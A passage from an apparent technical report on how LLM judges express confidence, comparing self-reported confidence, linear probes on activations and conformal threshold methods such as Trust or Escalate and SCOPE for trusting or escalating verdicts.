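The low ECEs are compatible with this because the models behaved much like the flat grader. GPT-OSS-120B's self-reported confidences clustered between 0.7 and 0.9, and its accuracy ranged from 74% to 79% across datasets. Confidences that stay close to the average accuracy can't produce a large ECE, but they also do little to separate right verdicts from wrong ones. Of all self-reported and token-probability confidences, 86% were above 0.8. On the self-reported scale, only ratings of 9 and 10 are above 0.8, so a threshold in that range has very few ratings to separate. A deployer who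 chose 0.8 because it sounded strict would send few answers to a teacher. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues advise basing the threshold on the confidences a model gives rather than on intuition.

Ties affected self-consistency the most. All five runs agreed on 89.5% of verdicts, so all of these had the top confidence of 1.0. The first point on a typical risk-coverage curve is therefore close to 90% coverage, with a risk close to the overall error rate of 22–31%, and no threshold can give a lower risk.

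The study also shows that averages such as ECE and AUROC can be a poor guide to coverage at low risk. On SciEntsBank, GPT-OSS-120B and Llama-3.3-70B were equally accurate, at 79%, and GPT-OSS-120B had the better ECE (0.081 against 0.117) and AUROC (0.656 against 0.602). But at 5% risk, GPT-OSS-120B could cover only 11.5% of the items, compared with 19.5% for Llama-3.3-70B. Similarly, on RiceChem and SciEntsBank, the large models' token probabilities had a higher AUROC than their self-reported confidences but lower coverage at 10% risk.

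More powerful graders may do better than these seven, but recalibrating these seven wouldn't have raised their coverage. A correction that preserved each model's confidence ranking could have brought its ECE close to zero without changing any coverage figure in the table.

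## Linear probes that make language-model judges more cautious

The seven graders of science answers got their confidence from their own output: a rating, a vote among repeated runs or the probability of a word. For every token (a word or piece of a word) that a language model reads or writes, each layer of the network also produces a list of numbers, called activations, that doesn't appear in the output. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes a growing body of work that finds signs of answer quality in these activations, which often disagree with the confidence the model expresses. In December 2025, Radharapu and colleagues at Meta tried to turn such signs into a calibrated confidence for judges.

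### From activations to a confidence

Their tool is a linear probe, about the simplest model that can predict anything from activations. It takes the activations h at one layer after the judge's last token, multiplies each number by a weight, and adds up the results and a constant:

confidence = w·h + b, cut off at 0 and 1

Training sets the weights w and the constant b but leaves the judge itself unchanged. It needs verdicts whose correctness somebody already knows, and it minimizes the Brier score, or average squared error. This pushes the probe towards true probabilities. If 70% of the verdicts with certain activations are right, giving them a confidence of c has an expected loss of

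0.7 × (1 − c)² + 0.3 × c²

which is smallest at c = 0.7.

A fully trained probe has an average confidence on the training verdicts close to the judge's accuracy on them, because otherwise adjusting the constant b would reduce the loss. On a new kind of item, the probe's confidence differs from that average only to the extent that the activations raise or lower it.

Radharapu and colleagues trained each probe on 4,000 pairs of chatbot responses from Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a collection of about 22,900 pairs. Half were pairs in which people had chosen the response they preferred, and half were answers to questions with checkable solutions, in fields such as maths, science and coding. They tested the probes on about 10,000 other PPE pairs and on two benchmarks not used in training, JudgeBench (620 pairs) and RewardBench (about 3,000).

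The eight judges were Llama 8B, Llama 70B, Qwen 32B, a fine-tuned version of each from the J1 family of judges, and two models that use only part of their network for each token, Llama Scout and GPT-OSS-20B. All reasoned in writing before giving a verdict. The prompt told them to express any uncertainty, so a probe could detect hedging in the text as well as anything the judge left unwritten. Probes on the middle layers worked best.

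The simplest alternative to the probe was stated confidence, a number from 0 to 100 that the judge gives with its verdict. The other two methods measured agreement among ten samples from the same judge, which takes about ten times as much computing. One used the share of samples that favored a response, and the other used the majority verdict and the share of samples that agreed with it. The table gives Kuiper values, which measure miscalibration (lower is better), for three of the judges.

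| Judge and test set | Stated confidence | Majority of ten | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, PPE checkable answers | 0.135 | 0.215 | 0.017 |
| Llama 70B, JudgeBench | 0.152 | 0.238 | 0.062 |
| Llama 70B, RewardBench | 0.035 | 0.040 | 0.065 |
| Qwen 32B, PPE checkable answers | 0.107 | 0.125 | 0.020 |
| Qwen 32B, JudgeBench | 0.103 | 0.159 | 0.055 |
| Qwen 32B, RewardBench | 0.023 | 0.034 | 0.092 |
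| J1 Llama 8B, PPE checkable answers | 0.219 | 0.279 | 0.047 |
| J1 Llama 8B, JudgeBench | 0.274 | 0.271 | 0.122 |
| J1 Llama 8B, RewardBench | 0.009 | 0.076 | 0.166 |

On checkable answers and on JudgeBench, the probe had the lowest Kuiper value for all eight judges. On human preferences, only the two methods that use ten samples beat it, and only for the two Qwen judges. On RewardBench, however, stated confidence beat the probe for seven of the eight judges, and the difference was very large for J1 Llama 8B.

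### Why stated confidence looks good on an easy test

The eight judges averaged 86% accuracy on RewardBench, the easiest of the test sets, and 67% on JudgeBench. Radharapu and colleagues argue that judges overstate their confidence everywhere, and that their accuracy on an easy test happens to be high enough to match it.

Afrin and Shihab prove that calibration error can never be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, and the same is true of ECE. In their results for J1 Llama 8B, the judge was right 84.4% of the time on RewardBench with an ECE of 0.007, so its average stated confidence must have been between 83.7% and 85.1%. On JudgeBench it was right only 54.9% of the time, with an ECE of 0.263. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence there was about 81%, which is only about 3 points lower than on RewardBench, although its accuracy was almost 30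 points lower. This suggests that the judge reported similar confidence whatever it was judging, and that its ECE was low on RewardBench because its accuracy there happened to be close to that confidence.

A deployer who checked this judge on RewardBench alone would have concluded that its calibration was nearly perfect. Calibration is therefore worth checking on items as hard as those the judge will grade in use, or at least on both an easy set and a hard one.

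### Why the probe looks bad on the same test

Radharapu and colleagues attribute the probe's poor results on RewardBench to its caution. Probes reduce overconfidence by giving high confidence to fewer verdicts, and those verdicts are more often right.

A simpler explanation is that the judges made more mistakes on the training pairs than on RewardBench. If a probe is trained on verdicts that are right 66% of the time, its confidence will be too low on items where the judge is right 89% of the time, unless the activations raise it enough. A "constant" grader, which ignores the activations and gives every verdict a confidence equal to the judge's training accuracy, shows how much this difference in accuracy could explain. Its ECE is the difference between the judge's training accuracy and its test accuracy. The training accuracies in the table are estimates based on the published accuracy on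 each part of PPE, assuming that the five sets of checkable questions contributed equally.

| Judge | Accuracy: training / JudgeBench / RewardBench | JudgeBench ECE: constant / probe | RewardBench ECE: constant / probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 57% / 55% / 74% | 0.020 / 0.119 | 0.174 / 0.145 |
| J1 Llama 8B | 60% / 55% / 84% | 0.055 / 0.135 | 0.240 / 0.190 |
| Llama 70B | 66% / 64% / 89% | 0.013 / 0.077 | 0.233 / 0.067 |
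| J1 Llama 70B | 70% / 67% / 94% | 0.028 / 0.074 | 0.247 / 0.140 |
| Qwen 32B | 72% / 80% / 94% | 0.073 / 0.059 | 0.214 / 0.106 |
| J1 Qwen 32B | 72% / 78% / 94% | 0.057 / 0.048 | 0.224 / 0.128 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 69% / 80% / 92% | 0.105 / 0.126 | 0.231 / 0.192 |
| Llama Scout | 54% / 58% / 62% | 0.041 / 0.077 | 0.084 / 0.088 |

On JudgeBench, the constant has a lower ECE than the probe for six of the eight judges. The comparison slightly favors the constant, because spreading 620 verdicts over several bins produces some ECE by chance, and the constant uses only one bin. Still, a grader that can't tell good verdicts from bad ones would have looked about as well calibrated as the probe. The probe did well on JudgeBench largely because the judges were about as accurate there as in training.

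On RewardBench the probes beat the constant for every judge except Llama Scout, so their confidence rose on the easier pairs, but not enough. Llama 70B's probe did best. Its ECE of 0.067 means its average confidence was at least 82%, which covers at least 17 points of the 23-point gap between the judge's training accuracy and its RewardBench accuracy. Only Scout fits the simpler explanation. Its accuracy was only 8 points higher on RewardBench than on its training pairs, and it is the only judge whose probe had a better Kuiper value there than its stated confidence did.

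The probes were at most slightly underconfident on new pairs from the training datasets, which suggests that probes are not inherently underconfident. Llama 70B's probe had an ECE of 0.025 on checkable answers, so its average confidence was within 2.5 percentage points of the judge's accuracy. Easy items don't necessarily cause underconfidence either. Qwen 32B was right on 95.6% of the PPE maths pairs, slightly more than on RewardBench, yet its probe had an ECE of only 0.032 on maths, compared with 0.106 on RewardBench. The training data included maths pairs, so the probe could learn that the judge is rarely wrong on them. RewardBench consists largely of chat and human preferences, and the same judge was right on only 67% of the preference pairs in PPE. The probe may have learned to give verdicts on chat low confidence, and then done so on RewardBench, where the judge was usually right.

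The choice of training loss matters too. Radharapu and colleagues also trained probes with cross-entropy, a loss that punishes confident mistakes much more severely than squared error does. The result on RewardBench reversed:

| Judge | JudgeBench Kuiper: squared error / cross-entropy | RewardBench Kuiper: squared error / cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.055 / 0.190 | 0.117 / 0.037 |
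| Qwen 32B | 0.068 / 0.155 | 0.123 / 0.032 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.099 / 0.160 | 0.143 / 0.036 |

Like stated confidence, the cross-entropy probes were badly calibrated on the hard test and well calibrated on the easy one, which suggests overconfidence. Cross-entropy has the harsher penalty but produced the more confident probes. This may be because a probe with thousands of weights can fit 4,000 training verdicts almost perfectly, and cross-entropy then keeps pushing its confidences towards 0 and 1. Whatever the cause, reading a judge's activations doesn't guarantee caution. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found the same with a model that forecasts events. Two kinds of probe on its activations were equally good at separating right forecasts from wrong ones, but one kind was persistently overconfident and the other was much better calibrated.

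The size of the RewardBench effect is also uncertain. The squared-error probe for Llama 70B has a Kuiper value of 0.117 in the comparison of losses but 0.065 in the main results, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

### Better ranking or a lower scale

A deployer who wants fewer errors at the same coverage needs a confidence that ranks verdicts better, since lowering every confidence in step only has the effect of raising the threshold. An appendix gives AUROCs on JudgeBench for seven of the judges:

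| Judge | Stated confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 46.8% | 52.4% |
| Llama 70B | 58.0% | 58.1% |
| J1 Llama 8B | 53.5% | 55.4% |
| J1 Llama 70B | 62.0% | 63.2% |
| Qwen 32B | 69.2% | 71.2% |
| J1 Qwen 32B | 68.9% | 69.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 64.5% | 62.0% |

The probe's average advantage is 1.2 points. With 620 pairs, an AUROC has a standard error of about 2 points, so most of these differences could be due to chance. Llama 8B gained the most, but its ranking only went from slightly worse than random to slightly better. For GPT-OSS, the probe did worse than stated confidence and much worse than "energy" (71.5%), a score computed from the model's raw output values.

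Llama 70B is the clearest case. The probe cut its Kuiper value on JudgeBench from 0.152 to 0.062 but barely changed its AUROC. Nearly all of the improvement was a change of scale, so a higher threshold on the stated confidence would probably have given similar protection. Neither the probe's confidence nor the stated confidence would support much automation on these pairs. If confidence followed one bell curve for right verdicts and another for wrong ones, as in the rough guide used earlier, an AUROC of 58% at this judge's accuracy would give almost no coverage at a risk of 10%.

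For Qwen 32B, improving ranking from 69.2% to 71.2% would raise coverage at 10% risk from about 38% to about 45%, on the same bell-curve assumption. That would usefully reduce the number of reviews if the 2-point gain is real, but one test of this size can't establish that it is.

AUROC could also fail to reflect an advantage for the probe among the most confident verdicts, where a cautious deployer would set the threshold. Even if the probe ranks verdicts no better, its continuous output lets the deployer set a threshold almost anywhere. Judges tend to state their confidence in round numbers, which leaves only a few thresholds to choose from.

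The comparison was also uneven because each probe learned from 4,000 labelled verdicts, while the stated confidences were not corrected using those labels. Even a crude correction would have lowered an overconfident judge's stated confidences. The 2026 paper *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, which studies models answering factual questions, makes a fairer comparison by fitting a correction to stated confidence on the same data it uses to train its linear probes. It also reports that two-layer probes performed no differently from linear ones.

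The internal signal that ranks answers best can differ from the one that is best calibrated. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) compared probes built on different signals. The probe that used the model's activations averaged over the text ranked answers best, with an AUROC of 82.8%, but its ECE was 22.7%. The best-calibrated probe had an ECE of 15.4% and an AUROC of 75.6%. The first probe may still be the better starting point, because a deployer can recalibrate its scores with labelled items but can't easily fix a poor ranking.

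### The claim about false positives

Radharapu and colleagues suggest that their probes' caution may benefit safety-critical uses that need few false positives, which for these judges means trusting few wrong verdicts. They don't report the natural measure of this, the share of a judge's wrong verdicts that clear the confidence threshold. Their evidence is a plot of accuracy among verdicts above each threshold and the observation that the probe places fewer verdicts there.

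Together, those two findings imply fewer wrongly trusted verdicts at the same threshold. But as with graders A and B, only a comparison at equal coverage would show whether the probe does better than a stricter threshold on stated confidence. Based on the AUROCs, the difference would probably be small for most of these judges.

The probes were also most cautious on RewardBench, where the judges were most accurate and caution was least needed. In a medical or legal setting, the danger is that the judge makes more mistakes than it did on the probe's training data, which would push the probe toward overconfidence instead. A probe trained on verdicts that were right 66% of the time would start 16 points too high on a specialty where the judge is right half the time. It might still assign lower confidence to harder items, but the method doesn't ensure this. None of the test sets was built to represent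 medical advice, legal reasoning or financial decisions, the three uses the paper names.

Caution also has drawbacks when it comes from training on different items. In one test, Afrin and Shihab accepted a judge's score whenever it was at least 0.5, then applied a standard correction that they had fitted on other kinds of task. The correction pushed so many scores below 0.5 that coverage fell from 74% to 37%, and their measure of decision costs rose by 44%.

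The case for using the probe in high-stakes grading is therefore weaker than it looks from the calibration figures. The probe would be a good choice for a deployer who can't adjust the threshold on stated confidence and whose items resemble the training pairs. A deployer who can adjust it should first test whether a stricter threshold is enough.

### Later studies of judges' activations

The closest studies from 2026 probe judges for slightly different things, so they don't directly replicate the Meta results. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) trained probes on 50 judges to predict which of two answers people preferred, so each probe gives its own verdict as well as a confidence. They compared the probe with the judge's own margin, the difference between its output scores for the two answers, on a measure of abstention where higher is better. On JudgeBench, the probe scored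 0.555 and the margin 0.567. On an easy RewardBench set, the probe scored 0.939 and the margin 0.876, though some of that gain probably came from better verdicts rather than better abstention.

The advantage was largest on LLMBar, a benchmark whose worse answers look better on the surface. The probes scored 0.822 there, while the judges' margins scored 0.431 because the judges tended to be more confident when they were wrong. Activations can therefore contain much information that the output lacks, at least when a superficial feature such as length misleads the judge. On JudgeBench, where length barely predicts which answer is right, the activations held little extra information for the probes to recover.

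Mukherjee and Sitaram's results on transfer are less encouraging than Meta's. A probe they trained on one benchmark and applied unchanged to another lost 29 points of accuracy. Training on several pooled datasets preserved a gain of 3 points on a dataset left out of training. Meta also trained its probes on a mixture, which may be one reason they transferred well to JudgeBench.

Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, used probes to predict whether a judge would change its verdict if the two responses swapped places. Checking this directly means running every comparison twice. On 534 JudgeBench pairs and four small judges, the probes reached AUROCs of 62–85%, which was 6 to 11 points better than a combination of the judge's stated confidence, output scores and verdict with the response lengths. Without further training, the probes reached 69–85% on another benchmark,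 MT-Bench.

These gains over stated confidence are larger than those of the Meta probes, but flips are easier to predict than correctness, which depends on the world as well as the judge. The judges were right on 47–51% of the pairs where they flipped and on 60–69% of the others, so even if a deployer caught every flip, at least 31% of the remaining verdicts would be wrong. Shaik and colleagues didn't test a threshold or measure how many second runs their probes would save.

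### What a deployer needs

A probe requires access to the judge's activations, which rules out closed models that a deployer can reach only through a company's interface. Training one also requires verdicts marked right or wrong. These are manageable to obtain for maths answers, but much harder where experts disagree or the correct verdict becomes known only years later. Each judge needs its own probe, and Radharapu and colleagues warn that retraining or fine-tuning the judge may make the old probe useless.

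Once trained, the probe adds almost no computation, because each verdict requires only a single weighted sum and no extra samples. This is an advantage over sampling the judge ten times for a deployer who already runs an open model and has the labels.

A deployer who changes the items needs fresh labels even if the judge stays the same, but perhaps not many. Afrin and Shihab tested judges that stated their confidence in words, including one frontier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. A correction fitted on one kind of task and applied to another worsened Sonnet's Brier score by 0.052 on average. The same type of correction, fitted on just 16 labelled items from the new task, improved the score by 0.052. This result comes from a single judge with 40 items per task, and nobody has yet shown that 16 labels would help a probe as much. But a probe also outputs a number between 0 and 1, so a deployer can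 correct it in the same way, and a small labelled sample would at least show whether the probe had become too cautious or too confident.

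## Setting a threshold with a statistical guarantee

With a labelled sample, a deployer can also choose a threshold with a statistical guarantee, such as 90% assurance that at most 10% of the trusted verdicts will be wrong. Most methods of choosing a threshold give no such guarantee. Texas, for example, sets the threshold for its state tests at a percentile of the grader's confidence scores, which fixes the coverage in advance but does not limit the error rate.

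*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) brought such guarantees to language-model judges. It built on an earlier method for neural networks and used a procedure from clinical trials to test many thresholds without accepting one that passed by chance. Its judges were Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-turbo, which newer models have overtaken, so its coverage figures are out of date. The method still applies because it makes no assumption about how the judge works.

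### From labelled items to a threshold

The deployer builds a calibration set by drawing a random sample of the items the judge will grade and having people mark it. The judge grades the same items and gives a confidence for each verdict, so for any threshold the deployer can count the trusted verdicts, n, and the errors among them, w.

The observed error rate, w/n, could be low by luck. The method therefore uses an upper bound on the true rate:

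bound = the largest rate R at which w or fewer errors in n verdicts would still have a probability of at least δ

Here δ is the chance of failure that the deployer will accept, such as 10%. Suppose 200 verdicts clear a threshold of 0.90 and 12 of them (6%) are wrong. If the true error rate were 8.8%, a sample of 200 would contain 12 or fewer errors about 10% of the time, and at higher error rates this would happen less often. The upper bound on the true error rate is therefore 8.8%. The bound is called exact because it is calculated from the binomial distribution rather than a bell-curve approximation.

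The table applies this to an invented calibration set of 500 items, with δ at 10%.

| Threshold | Trusted verdicts | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 120 | 5 | 4.2% | 7.6% |
| 0.90 | 200 | 12 | 6.0% | 8.8% |
| 0.85 | 260 | 19 | 7.3% | 9.8% |
| 0.80 | 310 | 26 | 8.4% | 10.8% |
| 0.75 | 370 | 35 | 9.5% | 11.7% |
| 0.70 | 410 | 43 | 10.5% | 12.7% |

The deployer starts at the strictest threshold, lowers it step by step, and stops before the bound exceeds the target. With a target of 10%, that gives a threshold of 0.85 and a coverage of 52%. A deployer who looked only at the observed rate would lower the threshold to 0.75, which gives a coverage of 74%.

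The order of the tests matters because the search stops at the first failure, however good the later thresholds look. Testing many thresholds makes it more likely that one with a high true error rate will pass by accident. With this stopping rule, however, the deployer can end up with a threshold whose true error rate is above 10% only if the first such threshold in the sequence passes its test, which happens at most one time in ten.

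The search also has to start at a threshold low enough for at least 22 calibration verdicts to clear it. With only 21, the upper bound on the error rate is above 10% even if every verdict is correct, so the search would end at its first step.

### Simulated annotators and a cascade of judges

The guarantee holds even if the confidence measure is poor, but then few verdicts clear the threshold. Jung and colleagues found that the usual measures were poor for judges that pick the better of two responses, so they designed another, called Simulated Annotators.

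The researchers show the judge five examples of one person's past choices and ask which response that person would prefer. They repeat this for five people and average the probabilities. If the five simulated annotators' probabilities for response A are 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7, the verdict is A with a confidence of 0.74. The table compares this confidence with the probability the judge assigns to its verdict without examples.

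| Judge and items | ECE: plain probability / simulated | AUROC: plain probability / simulated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, chat answers | 0.217 / 0.095 | 0.642 / 0.723 |
| GPT-4, summaries | 0.196 / 0.039 | 0.731 / 0.755 |
| GPT-3.5, summaries | 0.228 / 0.043 | 0.653 / 0.704 |
| Mistral-7B, chat answers | 0.374 / 0.075 | 0.457 / 0.632 |
| Mistral-7B, summaries | 0.306 / 0.103 | 0.613 / 0.654 |

Much of the gain doesn't depend on imitating real people, despite the method's name. When the researchers replaced the choices in GPT-4's examples with coin flips, its AUROC on chat answers was still 0.705 and its ECE 0.113. On summaries, coin flips lowered the ECE to 0.079 but left the AUROC almost unchanged, at 0.734. Averaging over several prompts seems to remove most of the overconfidence, and the real choices help somewhat in telling correct judgments from incorrect ones.

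Because even the weak judges now had usable confidence estimates, Jung and colleagues arranged the three judges in a cascade. Mistral-7B grades every item first. If its confidence is below its threshold, the item goes to GPT-3.5, and if that model's confidence is also too low, to GPT-4. If GPT-4's confidence is below its threshold too, the system abstains.

Each judge needs its own threshold, which the deployer sets using only the calibration items that the earlier judges passed on to it. The cascade's overall error rate is a weighted average of the rates at the three stages, so if each stage is below 10%, the overall rate is too. To keep the chance that any stage's bound fails at 10%, the deployer allows each stage a third of that chance. This makes the bounds stricter, so certifying a 10% error rate for the first judge takes 33 verdicts without an error instead of 22.

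### How often the method met its target

Jung and colleagues tested the cascade on summaries of Reddit posts and on chatbot answers. The target for agreement with the majority of human annotators was 90% for the summaries and 85% for the chatbot answers. They used 500 calibration items and repeated each test on 1,000 random splits of the data. Since δ was 10%, the method should have met its target in at least 900 of the 1,000 runs.

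| Method | Summaries: coverage / runs on target | Chatbot answers: coverage / runs on target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, every verdict trusted | 100% / 0.0% | 100% / 0.0% |
| GPT-4, confidence taken at face value | 89.6% / 42.0% | 95.2% / 0.1% |
| GPT-4, threshold fitted without the bound | 57.7% / 47.5% | 60.9% / 54.4% |
| Cascade, thresholds fitted with the bound | 55.7% / 90.8% | 63.2% / 91.0% |

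Taking the confidence at face value means setting the threshold at 0.90 for a target of 90%. The 42.0% looks too high. In the researchers' comparison of confidences, GPT-4 agreed with the annotators on at most 79% of the summaries. Even if every verdict it withheld had been wrong, agreement on the remaining 89.6% would average only 88%, which is below the target. The 0.1% on chatbot answers is probably a better indication of how well this approach works.

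If a deployer lowers the threshold until the observed error rate just meets the target, the true error rate has about a 50% chance of exceeding the target.

The table doesn't isolate the bound's effect on coverage. A bound by itself can only raise the threshold and reduce coverage, yet coverage with the bound is only two points lower on summaries and no lower on chatbot answers. The cascade must have made up the difference through its extra judges or its confidences.

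The savings also depend on how many annotators the deployer simulates. On chatbot answers, the cascade with five simulated annotators cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every item. With one, it cost 0.66 times as much and covered 60.9% of items, only 2.3 points fewer than with five. At an easier target of 80%, a cascade without GPT-4 covered 68.3% of items at 13% of the cost.

### The price of a strict target

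A 10% error rate is far too high for many high-stakes uses, and stricter targets need many more labels. If the calibration set contains no errors among n trusted verdicts, the bound is at or below a rate r when:

(1 − r)ⁿ ≤ δ

The table gives the smallest n at 90% assurance, with no errors and with one.

| Error rate to certify | Trusted verdicts needed, no errors | Trusted verdicts needed, one error |
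|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 38 |
| 5% | 45 | 77 |
| 1% | 230 | 388 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 3,889 |

Certifying an error rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many labels. These sample sizes are minimums that suffice only if the grader makes no errors, and even a good grader will often make one. A grader with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the 1% target, has only a 32% chance of making no errors in 230 verdicts. A deployer should plan for a larger sample, such as 800 trusted verdicts, which can contain up to four errors and still certify 1%.

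Only trusted verdicts count towards these numbers. If one item in ten clears the threshold, the judge has to grade about 2,300 items to produce 230 trusted verdicts. But the bound at a threshold depends only on the items that clear it, so people don't have to mark the rest. A deployer who decides in advance on the lowest threshold worth considering can run the judge first and pay for labels only on the items that clear that threshold.

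### A guarantee on average

Exact bounds meet the target by rejecting many verdicts, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, argue. They propose a looser rule that works like a budget. With a target of 10%, each correct trusted verdict adds 0.1 to the balance and each wrong one takes away 0.9. A threshold is acceptable if the balance is at least 1, and the deployer uses the lowest acceptable confidence threshold. The rule amounts to:

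wrong verdicts + 1 ≤ target × trusted verdicts

The extra 1 allows for the next item, which might be wrong. In the invented calibration set, a threshold of 0.75 passes because 35 + 1 is less than 37. A threshold of 0.70 fails because 43 + 1 is more than 41. The 0.75 threshold gives 74% coverage, compared with 52% under the exact bound.

With SCOPE, the deployer gives up assurance about the particular calibration set they have. Jung and colleagues guarantee that at least 90% of calibration sets lead to a threshold that meets the target. SCOPE guarantees that the error rate meets the target on average over all the calibration sets the deployer might have drawn. If half of those sets led to an error rate of 8% and half to 12%, at equal coverage, SCOPE's guarantee would hold for a 10% target, but a deployer who calibrated once couldn't tell which error rate they had.

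SCOPE's rule is at most one error stricter than fitting a threshold to the observed error rate. In Jung and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 with a threshold fitted that way met the target only about half the time. With a 10% target, SCOPE's error rates averaged 9.7–9.9% over 1,000 splits of the data, so close to the target that many individual splits probably also exceeded it.

An average guarantee can still suit an organisation that calibrates often. If an exam board sets a separate threshold for each of several hundred questions, some will exceed the target error rate and others will fall below it, but the error rate over all its trusted verdicts will be close to the average. A hospital that calibrates one grader once has no other thresholds to offset a bad one.

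SCOPE also uses its own confidence measure. Judges often favour whichever response comes first, so SCOPE presents each pair in both orders and averages the two probabilities. If a judge gives response A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.3 when it comes second, the average is 0.6, which is barely a preference. This takes two runs per pair, compared with five for Simulated Annotators, and Badshah and colleagues report that it ranks verdicts better. However, their version of Simulated Annotators took a majority vote instead of averaging probabilities. Five votes between two responses allow only three levels of confidence, so the comparison may understate how well the original performs.

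SCOPE's extra coverage probably comes mostly from its new confidence measure. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, the smallest judge had a coverage of 10% with a threshold fitted without any correction and 25% with SCOPE. SCOPE's stricter calibration rule can't by itself explain the increase, but the confidence measures also differed, because the uncorrected threshold used the judge's probability from a single order.

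### Searching the web before abstaining

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, by the same three researchers, returns to high-probability guarantees. Its judge decides whether an answer to a factual question is right without seeing a reference answer, and searches the web when it is unsure. One threshold applies to the judge's first verdict, and another to the verdict it gives after reading the top three search results. In calibration, the deployer tries every pair of thresholds and, among the pairs whose exact bound is below the target with δ at 5%, keeps the one with the highest coverage.

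Four small judges graded answers to 2,000 questions from each of four benchmarks, with half of the questions used for calibration. At an error target of 20%, the second attempt raised the coverage of one judge, Qwen3-8B, from 7% to 82% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and from 5% to 74% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts.

These figures don't have the full guarantee. The exact bound is valid for a pair of thresholds chosen in advance, but the researchers picked the best of up to a million pairs, so the chosen pair may have met the target by luck. In an appendix, they correct for this by dividing the 5% allowance by the number of pairs. At the 20% target, coverage then drops from 74% to 30% on HotpotQA and from 82% to 5% on Natural Questions. At a 10% target, it drops from 63% to 1% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

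Badshah and colleagues consider the correction much too harsh, because neighbouring thresholds select nearly the same verdicts. They believe a valid method could reach coverage closer to the uncorrected figures than to the corrected ones. Average error rates in their tests stayed below the target without the correction, which is reassuring but isn't a guarantee. A deployer could avoid much of the loss of coverage by fixing a coarse grid of thresholds in advance. At a 10% target, certifying a single pair of thresholds takes at least 29 verdicts with no errors. The minimum rises to 160 with a million pairs, but only to 73 with ten values for each threshold, which makes 100 pairs.

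The contribution of the web search is also less clear than it appears. Badshah and colleagues write that methods without retrieved evidence reached a coverage of at most 7% on HotpotQA at the 20% target. But in one of their controls, the judge got the second prompt with the space for search results left empty, and its coverage was 57%. About three quarters of the gain from 5% to 74% therefore appeared without any retrieved evidence. Perhaps the empty space made the judge more likely to reject answers, many of which were wrong.

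The paper also reports coverage at a fixed error target, which was missing from Meta's work on probes. Replacing the judge's output probability with a small probe on its activations raised coverage on Natural Questions from 24% to 42% at a 15% error target, but lowered it on TriviaQA from 63% to 14% at a 10% target. Fine-tuning an add-on to the judge to predict its own correctness worked better, raising coverage on HotpotQA from 4% to 44% at a 10% target. None of these figures includes the correction for searching over pairs.

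The three methods can be set side by side at a target of 10%. The ranges run from the worst judge to the best.

| Method and items | Guarantee | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| *Trust or Escalate*, summaries | holds for at least 90% of calibration sets | 56% |
| *SCOPE*, MT-Bench | holds on average over calibration sets | 25–54% |
| *SCOPE*, Chatbot Arena | holds on average over calibration sets | 43–58% |
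| *SCOPE*, RewardBench | holds on average over calibration sets | 59–98% |
| *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, TriviaQA | 95%, but only for thresholds fixed in advance | 32–78% |
| *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, HotpotQA | 95%, but only for thresholds fixed in advance | 2–30% |

These results can't be used to rank the methods because the judges and items differ too much. The 98% on RewardBench, for example, came from a judge that was wrong on only 12% of the pairs to begin with. Difficulty and the target both matter more than the choice of method. With a target of 5%, SCOPE's coverage on MT-Bench was only 2–7%.

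### Ranges instead of verdicts

Many graders give a score instead of a yes or no. Conformal prediction, the family of methods that includes SCOPE, can turn that score into a range that contains the human score with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Papers on conformal prediction call this probability "coverage", which is different from the share of items on which a deployer uses the verdict. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng et al., 2025) builds such ranges for the ratings of language-model judges.

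A valid range can be too wide to be informative. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar had four judges rate summaries from 1 to 5. On average, the sets of possible scores contained about 3.0 of the five scores for relevance, 3.9 for coherence, and 4.9 for fluency and consistency, where they excluded almost nothing. The width is still useful for deciding which summaries a person should read, because different judges tended to have wide sets for the same summaries.

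### Where the guarantee stops

All of these guarantees assume that the items being graded come from the same source as the calibration set. Jung and colleagues tested one departure from this by calibrating on answers from some chatbots and grading answers from others. At the 85% target, coverage was 55.4%, compared with 63.2% in the ordinary test, and the method still met its target in 91.0% of runs. That is encouraging, but the shift was mild, since the questions still came from the same website. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* also tested a single change, repeating the web searches about three months later. The error rate stayed below the target even though many of the pages had changed.

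No theorem covers larger shifts of this kind, and the standard remedy is to calibrate again. Badshah and colleagues say this is necessary whenever the task, the judge or the model producing the answers changes. Recalibrating a threshold takes more labels than correcting a judge's confidence scores. Afrin and Shihab improved a judge's calibration on a new task with 16 labelled items, but even if 16 trusted verdicts contain no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is 13%, which is too high to certify a 10% limit. Between calibrations, a deployer can have people check a random sample of the trusted verdicts and apply the same bound to the results.

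The guarantee also covers trusted verdicts as a whole, so the error rate for one group can be much higher. Suppose a grader has 1,000 trusted verdicts on essays, 900 for native speakers and 100 for language learners. If 18 of the native speakers' verdicts and 32 of the learners' are wrong, the overall error rate is 5%, but the learners' error rate is 32%. Calibrating each group separately fixes this, but it multiplies the number of labels needed. Certifying a 1% error rate in five groups takes at least 1,150 trusted verdicts, or 1,950 if the 90% assurance has to hold for all five groups at once.

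A judge that passes or fails answers could also keep within a 10% error rate while nearly all its errors were false passes. A deployer who uses separate thresholds for passes and fails, as described earlier, can certify each one. MAPIE's *Risk Control for LLM as a Judge with Abstention*, a worked example from an open-source library, uses two thresholds on a judge's score for whether an answer is made up, and abstains when the score falls between them.

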